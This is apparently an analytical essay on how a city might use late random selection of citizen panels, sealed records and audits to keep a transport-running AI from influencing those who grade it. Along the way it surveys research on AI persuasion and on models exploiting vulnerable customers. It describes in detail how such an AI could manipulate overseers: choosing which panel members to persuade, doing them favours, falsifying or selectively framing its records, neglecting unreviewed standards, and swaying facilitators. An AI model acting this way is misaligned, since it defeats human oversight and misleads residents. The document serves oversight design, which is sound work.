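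Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they had been given, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble to do so. The nine open-source models exploited customers who mentioned money trouble 10.4 percentage points more often than those who were comfortably off, after allowing for what the models did without a goal. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were about 20 points.

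Two OpenAI models did not fit this pattern. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the sales goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. Developers can therefore build models that avoid this pattern, at least in short sales conversations.

The study used invented customers and measured what the models wrote, not what anyone bought. As evidence of the effect on people, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

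Unlike these models, the city's AI would not be told what to promote. It would have to learn that a roads mandate brings it more reward. Jiang and colleagues show how readily most current models exploit personal information once they have a goal. Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce this exploitation without anyone asking for it. In neither experiment could a model change the standard by which people would later judge it.

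Auditors who read the AI's messages could catch some of this. A detector given both the customer's message and the reply distinguished exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy. Detectors also usually identified whether a push came from a goal the business had set, unless the models were instructed to conceal that goal. Detectors trained only on examples without concealment then did little better than chance, but adding concealed examples to their training improved them greatly.

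### Nine points in nine minutes

In all of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers instructed the AI to persuade people about ordinary politics. The results show how persuasive a chatbot can be when told to persuade, but they do not show that an AI would try to influence its own mandate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of the models for about nine minutes. Across 707 issues, the conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. People who had disagreed with the statement moved by 15.2 points.

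Chatbots changed people's views less on candidates than on policies. In a study by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature at the same time, a chatbot argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The American sample was 2,306 people, and there were similar effects in Canada and Poland, according to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After about six minutes, Harris voters had moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Few changed how they planned to vote. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost. A city's choice between roads and buses is probably more like the Massachusetts proposal, because few people have a lifelong loyalty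 to roads or buses.

The worked model requires the percentage of people who change sides as an input, and a 9.4-point shift in average agreement does not measure that. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did measure changes of side in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. One conversation raised the share of Americans who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

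Opinions expressed in a survey may not carry over to a vote, but AI can also change some behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour towards real petitions, and found sizable effects. Chatbots have also overtaken the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against paid online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

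Providing information was the most effective method of persuasion in the British study. A model told to argue with facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. The models' claims were often wrong, particularly those of the most persuasive models, but the errors do not seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it became no more persuasive.

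Fact-checking the city's AI would therefore be worthwhile but might not make it much less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. For example, a report that listed every mended road but left the bus delays to an appendix would pass a fact-check.

### Tailored words and chosen listeners

A city has more reason to hide its panel if an AI persuades better when it knows who it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving models personal information, including people's starting opinions, their reasons for them, and their age, gender and politics. Personalizing the messages added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not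 clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But the British study was far larger and covered many more issues, so its small figure is the better guide for political conversations between strangers and chatbots.

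Knowing who is on the panel can be valuable to an AI even if tailoring its messages gains it little. In these experiments, personal information changed what the chatbot wrote, but the researchers decided whom it talked to. An AI with a list of panel members could choose its listeners, skipping those who already favoured roads and putting all its effort into persuading the rest until it had a majority. The worked model assumes no gain from tailoring, so its 450-fold difference between a named panel member and a townsperson comes entirely from choosing listeners.

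A late draw also doesn't stop the AI from tailoring its messages. An AI that has handled everybody's complaints for a year can write each of ten million residents a personal letter without knowing who will serve.

The experiments also tested only the effect of words. The city's AI can also do favours, such as mending the road outside somebody's house or answering their complaints first, and these have to go to particular people. Nobody in the studies received a favour, so the 0.43-point figure doesn't measure how much favours influence people.

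### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, usually for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the payment at the end.

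The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by one point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. (A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small effect.)

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it more chances. But people who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others were no more persuaded, so passing remarks also seem to be only weakly persuasive. Users still noticed the remarks. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

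The city's AI would have far more openings, because residents already contact it about roads and buses. It would still face the second problem, since a remark about smooth roads at the end of a reply about a late bus may achieve little and may annoy residents who have just waited forty minutes. Velez and colleagues expect the loss of users to discourage a company, but residents could not switch to a competitor, so annoying them would discourage the AI only if they gave it lower marks.

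Even a one-point rise in support would be valuable in a close decision. In the town with 48% support for roads, it would raise the chance of a roads mandate from 34% to about 42%, the same gain as winning over all the gullible supporters of buses. With a stake of 1,000,000, that gain is worth nearly 80,000, and drawing the panel late does not reduce it.

### The price of a changed mind

Chen and colleagues worked out what it would cost to persuade voters by chatbot. The main expense was recruiting people to talk, since computing cost only about $0.05 a conversation. A conversation cost about $2.39 in total with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and up to $3.68 with people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The initial gain of 13 percentage points shrank to about five within five weeks of a conversation, so one lasting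 change of mind took about 20 conversations and cost between $48 and $74.

They estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, but the comparison is biased toward the chatbot. They assumed that chatbots work as well in real life as in an experiment, but that advertisements work only 1% as well, the lowest estimate any of their 12 experts gave. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

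Suppose the stake in the worked model is a million dollars, and the town names a panel on which 48 members favor roads and 53 favor buses. The AI needs three more votes. Talking to all 53 would cost between $127 and $195. If each has a 5% chance of changing sides permanently, the AI has about an even chance of winning at least three, and that chance is worth about half a million dollars. Under a late draw, the same 53 conversations with supporters of buses would win over two or three townspeople. The conversations would then be worth about $2,000, or about $2 in a city of ten million.

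At these prices, a late draw would deter the AI in the city but not in the town. The result depends on the stake, so the table gives the stake above which changing a mind is worth the cost. The table is for a panel of 101 and an evenly divided pool.

| How the AI changes minds | Cost per mind | Member of a named panel | Resident of a town of 10,000, late draw | Resident of a city of ten million, late draw |
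|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations through Meta advertisements | $74 | $930 | $92,000 | $92 million |
| Conversations through Prolific | $48 | $600 | $60,000 | $60 million |
| Video advertisements, median expert estimate | $7 | $90 | $9,000 | $9 million |
| Conversations that cost only the computing | $1 | $13 | $1,200 | $1.2 million |

The bottom row is the worrying one. It describes an AI that residents already write to, so it doesn't have to pay for their attention. If a twentieth of them changed their minds after a five-cent conversation, each changed mind would cost a dollar. In the large city, it would then be worthwhile to try to persuade everybody for a stake of a little over a million dollars, which is small next to the billions a city that size probably spends on transport each year.

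This row is also the least realistic, because it assumes that residents who write about a late bus will stay for a full argument about the city's priorities. Few people seem to want that sort of conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering payment for a chat, 73 wrote at least two messages. If all 10,000 residents saw such an advertisement and responded at the same rate, about 88 would talk and four or five would change their minds. That would raise the AI's chance of a roads mandate by about a third of a percentage point.

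The evidence therefore allows two opposite conclusions about the late draw. If an AI can reach everybody almost for free, and a generic argument works about as well as a tailored one, hiding the panel does little to reduce the AI's influence. It can send the same case for smooth roads to the whole city, including whoever is later drawn. If attention is scarce and each conversation has to be paid for, the draw reduces the AI's influence a great deal, because the AI must hold many thousands of times as many conversations to have the same effect on the panel.

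The second conclusion looks right for a company or campaign that has to recruit its listeners, but it is less clear for an AI that runs a public service. Velez and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since their chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and still achieved little. But they had told it to be discreet, and they acknowledge a determined company might achieve more, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it.

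### Opinions that drift back

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The American election study also found weaker effects a month later.

Fading reduces the value of long-term cultivation. In the town that draws a new panel every month for ten years, a permanent change of mind was worth about 89,000 to the AI. That would fall to about 1,200 if only 40% of the effect survived each month, or to about 36,000 if the effect dropped to 40% after the first month and then stayed there. The follow-ups stopped after about a month, so they don't show which figure is closer to the truth. An AI could also repeat its arguments, though the effect did not clearly build up in the eight-week experiment.

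Because the effect fades, the AI also has a reason to wait until just before the draw. Suppose every resident of the town had one conversation with it, as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' first study. If the draw took place five weeks later, support for roads would be 53% instead of 48%, and roads would have a 73% chance of winning. If it took place the next day, support would be about 61% and the chance of winning about 99%.

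The town could respond by forbidding the AI to discuss transport priorities with residents for the last month or so before the draw. Nobody else could use that month to approach the members, as they could with a named panel, because the members wouldn't have been drawn yet. But the AI would still have to answer questions about buses and roads, and somebody would have to decide which answers amounted to persuasion. Residents would also forget some of what they had learned from its honest reports.

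## Panels that judge a decision already taken: citizen review and AI mandates

Somebody has to tell a panel what happened during the year, and whoever does so can influence its members after the draw, when the lottery no longer protects them. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that this danger varies with the panel's task, and that people chosen by lot are hardest to manipulate when they review a single decision that officials have already made.

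### A jury for official decisions

Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries" to review decisions such as the approval of a merger or the award of a defence contract. A lottery would pick jurors from the whole population, and service would be compulsory. The jurors would sit for a few weeks at most and hear advocates for and against the decision. They would then answer one yes-or-no question, fixed in advance, usually whether officials had favoured a private interest at the expense of a defined public one.

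The details would vary with the subject. A jury might meet only if an outside group appealed, or it might automatically review every contract above a certain value. Lawmakers could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the company winning a defence contract had manipulated officials, but require challengers to a large merger to show only that it would harm the public. The jury could overturn a decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review. Bagg expects the threat of review to matter more than the verdicts, because it would discourage officials from doing favours.

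Private interests also have less to offer jurors than they have to offer officials. A career regulator may go easy on a company that could later employ her, but few jurors have such careers to advance. A company could still try bribes or threats, which Bagg considers much easier to police.

He also mentions a precedent from ancient Athens, where citizens chosen by lot audited certain officeholders as they left office. The city in the transport example asks its panel to do something similar in December.

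### Why a broad question gives helpers power

Most modern advocates of sortition want citizens chosen by lot to make laws. Bagg thinks most people are capable of this but would need years of training. A legislature has no fixed subject, and money it spends on one problem can't go to another, so its members have to understand many policies at once.

Whoever provides the training can shape what members think. Shorter terms give members less time to be corrupted but make them more dependent on the facilitators who explain the issues. Giving each panel a single issue doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody must first decide how to divide the issues and which matter most. Bagg compares this to regulators who rely on an industry for their information and end up favouring it by default.

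A review avoids much of this. The law already supplies the standard, so jurors can learn what they need in days. The advocates on each side can do most of the teaching, and since everyone knows whom they represent, they cannot pass off a one-sided view as neutral help. People can also recognise a bad decision without knowing the best one. For example, experts may disagree about how to auction broadcasting frequencies, but they agree that bribing the auctioneer is wrong.

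The December panel has two tasks: grading the past year, which resembles Bagg's review, and setting next year's priorities, which is closer to making a law. If Bagg is right, the AI will find it easier to influence the panel when it sets priorities, and that is also where an easier mandate would benefit the AI most.

### Powerful members who answer to nobody

The two main critics relevant to Bagg's proposal wrote before he did and attacked legislatures chosen by lot. He accepts much of their criticism, but some of their arguments also apply to his juries.

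Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021), argue that elections are useful because they both give officials power and hold them accountable for it. Members chosen by lottery have power but don't need to please voters later. If a trade group becomes known for giving good jobs to people who have served, current members have a reason to help it and no election to fear. The city's AI could build a similar reputation by repairing past members' streets.

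A city could punish members who abused their position, but Landa and Pevnick expect this to put cautious people off serving. Those who still accepted would tend to be risk-takers and people who enjoy fame, even if they matched the population on age and education. Compulsory service would prevent that, but Landa and Pevnick compare it to *The Hunger Games* and think that forcing people to serve and then punishing them for doing it badly restricts freedom too much.

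Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, concentrates on lobbying, on which spending in the United States exceeds campaign spending by about five to one. Companies and trade associations account for about 84% of what interest groups spend on lobbying. Abolishing elections would therefore leave the larger channel of political influence open. Umbers also cites evidence that lobbyists gain power in legislatures with term limits, because new members know less and rely on them for information. The same could happen on panels chosen by lot, where every member would be new.

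Umbers also argues that citizens' assemblies have a good record of careful and fair discussion, but that almost all of them only give advice. Outsiders have little reason to lobby an advisory body, and its members lose little by being public-spirited. He admits that he cannot say how much worse a panel with real power would behave, because no modern one has had the power to make law. Any forecast about a panel that could bind an AI lacks the same evidence.

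Bagg answers that his jurors would have little time to form relationships with anyone and a task too small to need much help. He adds that courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about lobbying and future jobs. It is weaker on information, because even a narrow question may depend on records that only one side holds.

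### When the interested party also keeps the files

Landa and Pevnick describe two dilemmas for designers of such a body. In the first, long terms give special interests time to win members over, while short terms leave members dependent on the permanent staff. In a human government these are usually different groups, so a designer can decide which is the greater risk. The city's AI is both, because it has a stake in the verdict and also runs the service. A shorter hearing gives it less time to court the panel but makes the panel rely more on what it has written. The city can avoid this only if someone else also collects information.

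The second dilemma is that a body with little power is hardly worth corrupting but also achieves little. Landa and Pevnick discuss a proposal for a citizens' body that could veto one act of Congress a year. Congress could respond by splitting its programme into many small acts. Similarly, an AI that knew the panel would ask only about night buses could run them perfectly and neglect the station lifts.

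The city could choose the question by lot after the AI has acted, as it does the panel. Suppose it writes twenty standards in January and draws one in December. If neglecting a standard saves the AI effort worth two marks, the penalty for getting caught must exceed 40 marks, because each standard has only a one in twenty chance of being reviewed. If five panels each reviewed a different standard, that chance would rise to one in four, and a penalty of just over eight marks would be enough.

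Narrowing the choice of next year's priorities is harder. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), a draft paper, proposes that large, short-term juries choose among bills and appointees put forward by elected legislators. This makes the jurors' task manageable but gives power to whoever writes the options. Landa and Pevnick argue that when a chamber can only accept or reject proposals, legislators need only offer it something slightly better than the present law.

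Suppose buses get 30% of the city's budget, and the panel's middle member wants them to get 60%. If she cares only about how close the share is to 60%, she will accept any proposal between 30% and 90%. A drafter who prefers roads can propose 31% and win. The AI might therefore gain more by influencing the drafter than by influencing the panel. Allowing rival groups to submit proposals would help, because a bus users' association could propose 60%.

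Bagg worries most that another body with a veto will block useful reforms and protect the status quo. For the city, what happens after a "no" vote therefore matters as much as the question put to the panel. If last year's priorities stay in force whenever the panel rejects a change, an AI that favors those priorities only has to make every change look risky.

Landa and Pevnick would let citizens chosen by lot inform voters and officials but not decide. They think it is healthy for the public to give such a panel's view only partial weight, because outsiders have more reason to corrupt a panel the more people defer to it. In the city's case, the panel would hold an advisory vote in December and the elected council would make the final decision. The council would be easier to remove than an unpopular panel, but the AI would know the council members' names all year.

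### The nearest published proposals

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to draw a panel by lot after an AI has acted so that the AI cannot cultivate its members. Some advocates of juries argue that people who hear evidence together, away from outside messages, are harder for AI to manipulate, but this argument is not about when the jurors are drawn.

Two proposals for human officials come close. The GovLab's *Proposal 13 for ICANN* suggested that staff and volunteer officials at ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, report to small groups of the public, assigned at random, partly to increase oversight after the fact. *Constituency Juries* (2025), which builds on Bagg's work, proposes that about 50 constituents chosen by lot question their elected representative every month. They could censure the representative or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory, in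 overlapping three-month terms.

The constituency jury is designed to watch a representative constantly, so it gives up most of the benefit of drawing jurors late. If a third of the jurors left each month, about 33 of the 50 would return for the next session, and the representative would have a month to try to win them over. That may be acceptable for a politician, whom voters can also remove at an election. It would work less well for an AI, which could study each juror's questions and adjust its conduct before the next meeting.

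### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have already asked members of the public what their systems should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults to reflect the country's population. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained an experimental model on it. The participants voted before the model existed, so it could not influence them. The vote did not bind Anthropic, which decided how to edit the suggestions and what to do with the result.

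In the same year, OpenAI ran a grant programme for democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its event announcement, *Collective Alignment*.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choice, without ever reading the Model Spec itself.

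OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and on average its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

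This exercise took place after OpenAI wrote its rules and before it revised them. It resembles a review, but the participants judged sample replies rather than what a model had done with real users over a year. The result was advisory, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to reflect.

The stage after the survey is the most relevant to a late draw. In one of OpenAI's two methods, a reasoning model read the disagreements, proposed changes to the rules and tested which changes brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI warns that the results of the automated method depend on which model interprets the rules. Nothing suggests that the models steered the outcome, but a model that favored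 easier rules would have had far more influence at this stage than any one of the thousand participants, even if the participants' names had been hidden.

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports on a test of citizen juries as a method for AI ethics. A jury of Brussels residents discussed using an AI system to distribute electricity during brownouts, when there is too little power for everyone. They considered how such a system should be used, a broader question than whether one had done what it was told.

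### One December in the city

A city that wanted to combine a late draw with Bagg's kind of review could proceed as follows:

1. In January the council publishes twenty standards for the year and says what will happen if the AI fails one.
2. At the end of November the period under review ends, and an auditor seals a copy of the AI's records.
3. For two weeks auditors check the records, while advocates for and against the AI question it and prepare their cases.
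4. On a Friday in mid-December the city draws one standard and 101 residents.
5. On Saturday the panel hears both sides, without any contact with the AI.
6. On Sunday the members discuss the case and vote in secret on whether the AI met the standard.

Most of the preparation happens before the draw, so the exposure time is only about two days, longer than in Athens but much shorter than in a citizens' assembly. To keep the pool large, the city would have to make service compulsory, as Bagg proposes, and announce the weekend in January so people could keep it free.

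Ending the period of action is difficult because the buses still have to run. During the two weeks of preparation, the AI could keep to a frozen timetable, mend roads in the order faults were reported and send residents only routine notices. The city would also need to cancel any messages and repairs that the AI had scheduled in November for December. If the AI knew the closing date, it could save its most popular work for the fortnight before it. The council could reduce this risk by drawing the date by lot from the last few weeks of the year, though it would then have to move the hearing too.

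### A record the AI wrote itself

Sealing the record stops the AI from changing an entry after it learns which standard the panel will review, but the entries could still be false. The AI could have recorded late buses as punctual all year, or blamed every delay on bad weather.

Auditors can catch false entries by comparing a random sample with a source the AI does not control, such as the ticket machines or a person at the bus stop. If every journey has such a source and 5% of the entries are false, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one false entry. If 1% are false, the chance falls to 63%, and the auditors need about 300 entries to raise it to 95%. They should choose the sample after sealing the record, so that the AI cannot keep false entries out of the sample.

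An auditor cannot find what the AI left out by sampling entries in the record. The auditor has to start with residents who complained and look for their complaints in the record. The city could also rule that gaps count against the AI. This would give the AI a reason to keep full records, but would sometimes penalise it for gaps caused by a faulty ticket machine.

Selective emphasis is harder to deal with, because every entry may be accurate. Bagg's advocates should help, since the one arguing against the AI has a reason to read the appendix on bus delays. She needs access to the raw data and enough time to use it. If she has to rely on the AI's summary, both sides will be arguing from what the AI chose to include.

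### The people who run the hearing

Bagg expects competing advocates to reduce the need for facilitators but not remove it. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) says that citizen juries work best with a clearly defined question but also need independent facilitation. Somebody has to decide how long each side speaks, which documents are relevant and what to do when one member talks over the others.

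That person may be a better target than any panel member. Suppose a similar hearing in the worked model's town of 10,000 decides whether roads or buses come first. A biased facilitator who raises each member's chance of voting for roads from 48% to 53% would be worth about 384,000 to the AI, as much as the model's year-long publicity campaign. A weak advocate for buses could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

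The town should therefore draw the facilitator late too. But it may have only twenty people with the right training. Each would then still be worth about 19,000 to the AI before the draw, far more than the 50 needed to mend the road outside their home. Hiring facilitators from distant towns that the AI does not serve would enlarge the pool and make favours harder to deliver.

Advocates cannot be drawn so late, because they need weeks to prepare. Choosing people with an interest in winning is safer. A bus users' association would probably notice if its lawyer argued badly, and could complain or replace her.

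### Questions only the AI can answer

Keeping the AI away from the panel requires a hotel and a meeting room whose booking, post and telephones the AI doesn't run, as well as a ban on messages. The city should withhold from the AI any questionnaires the members have filled in. Lawyers in important trials often pay consultants to study such forms and advise them which jurors to reject, and *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares consultants with machine-learning models that use the same forms. The city's AI would also have a year of residents' complaints to draw on.

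But the panel may need the AI's knowledge. If the AI withdrew forty night buses in March, perhaps nobody else knows why. The advocates can ask it the obvious questions during the two weeks of preparation, with both sides present. It has to answer without knowing who will read its replies.

New questions will still come up on Saturday. A clerk could pass these on in writing without naming the member who asked, and let both advocates comment on the reply. But if the panel asks how many wheelchair users were stranded when a bus failed to arrive, the AI can guess, even without a name, that sympathy matters and write its answer to appeal to it. The strictest rule would forbid new questions and let the members treat an unexplained gap as they saw fit. That would protect them from the AI's influence, but they might condemn it for a decision that had a good explanation.

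### How narrow a question, and how fast a vote

An auditor can check whether 90% of night buses arrived within ten minutes of the timetable, without a panel. Residents are useful when the standard requires judgement, such as whether the AI gave night buses the priority that the council had promised. But the more judgement a question requires, the more the hearing can sway the answer, so any question that needs residents also leaves room for influence.

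The burden of proof also has to be settled in January. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of concluding that the AI failed the standard. The panel will find against the AI about 98% of the time if a simple majority is enough, but only about 8% of the time if two-thirds of the members must agree. An AI that could influence this rule would have little need to influence who served on the panel.

A short hearing may produce a poor judgement. If each member independently has a 55% chance of reaching the right answer, a majority of 101 will be right about 84% of the time. If a longer hearing raised each member's chance to 60%, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. An extra day or two might be worth the additional exposure if the panel could be kept isolated. But if the evidence misleads people and each has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 16% of the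 time. Enlarging the panel would make this worse, because the added members would hear the same misleading evidence.

The secret vote protects members from rewards and threats, but nobody has to give reasons, so an outsider cannot tell whether the panel misunderstood the question. Bagg's option of sending a decision for further review would help. An adverse verdict could lead to a full inquiry by auditors, with the penalty suspended until they finished. The city should also send a random share of favourable verdicts to an inquiry, since a panel that the AI had misled would usually find in its favour. The inquiry would correct some of the mistakes a panel makes in a hurried weekend, but it might last for months, and the AI would know who the auditors were.
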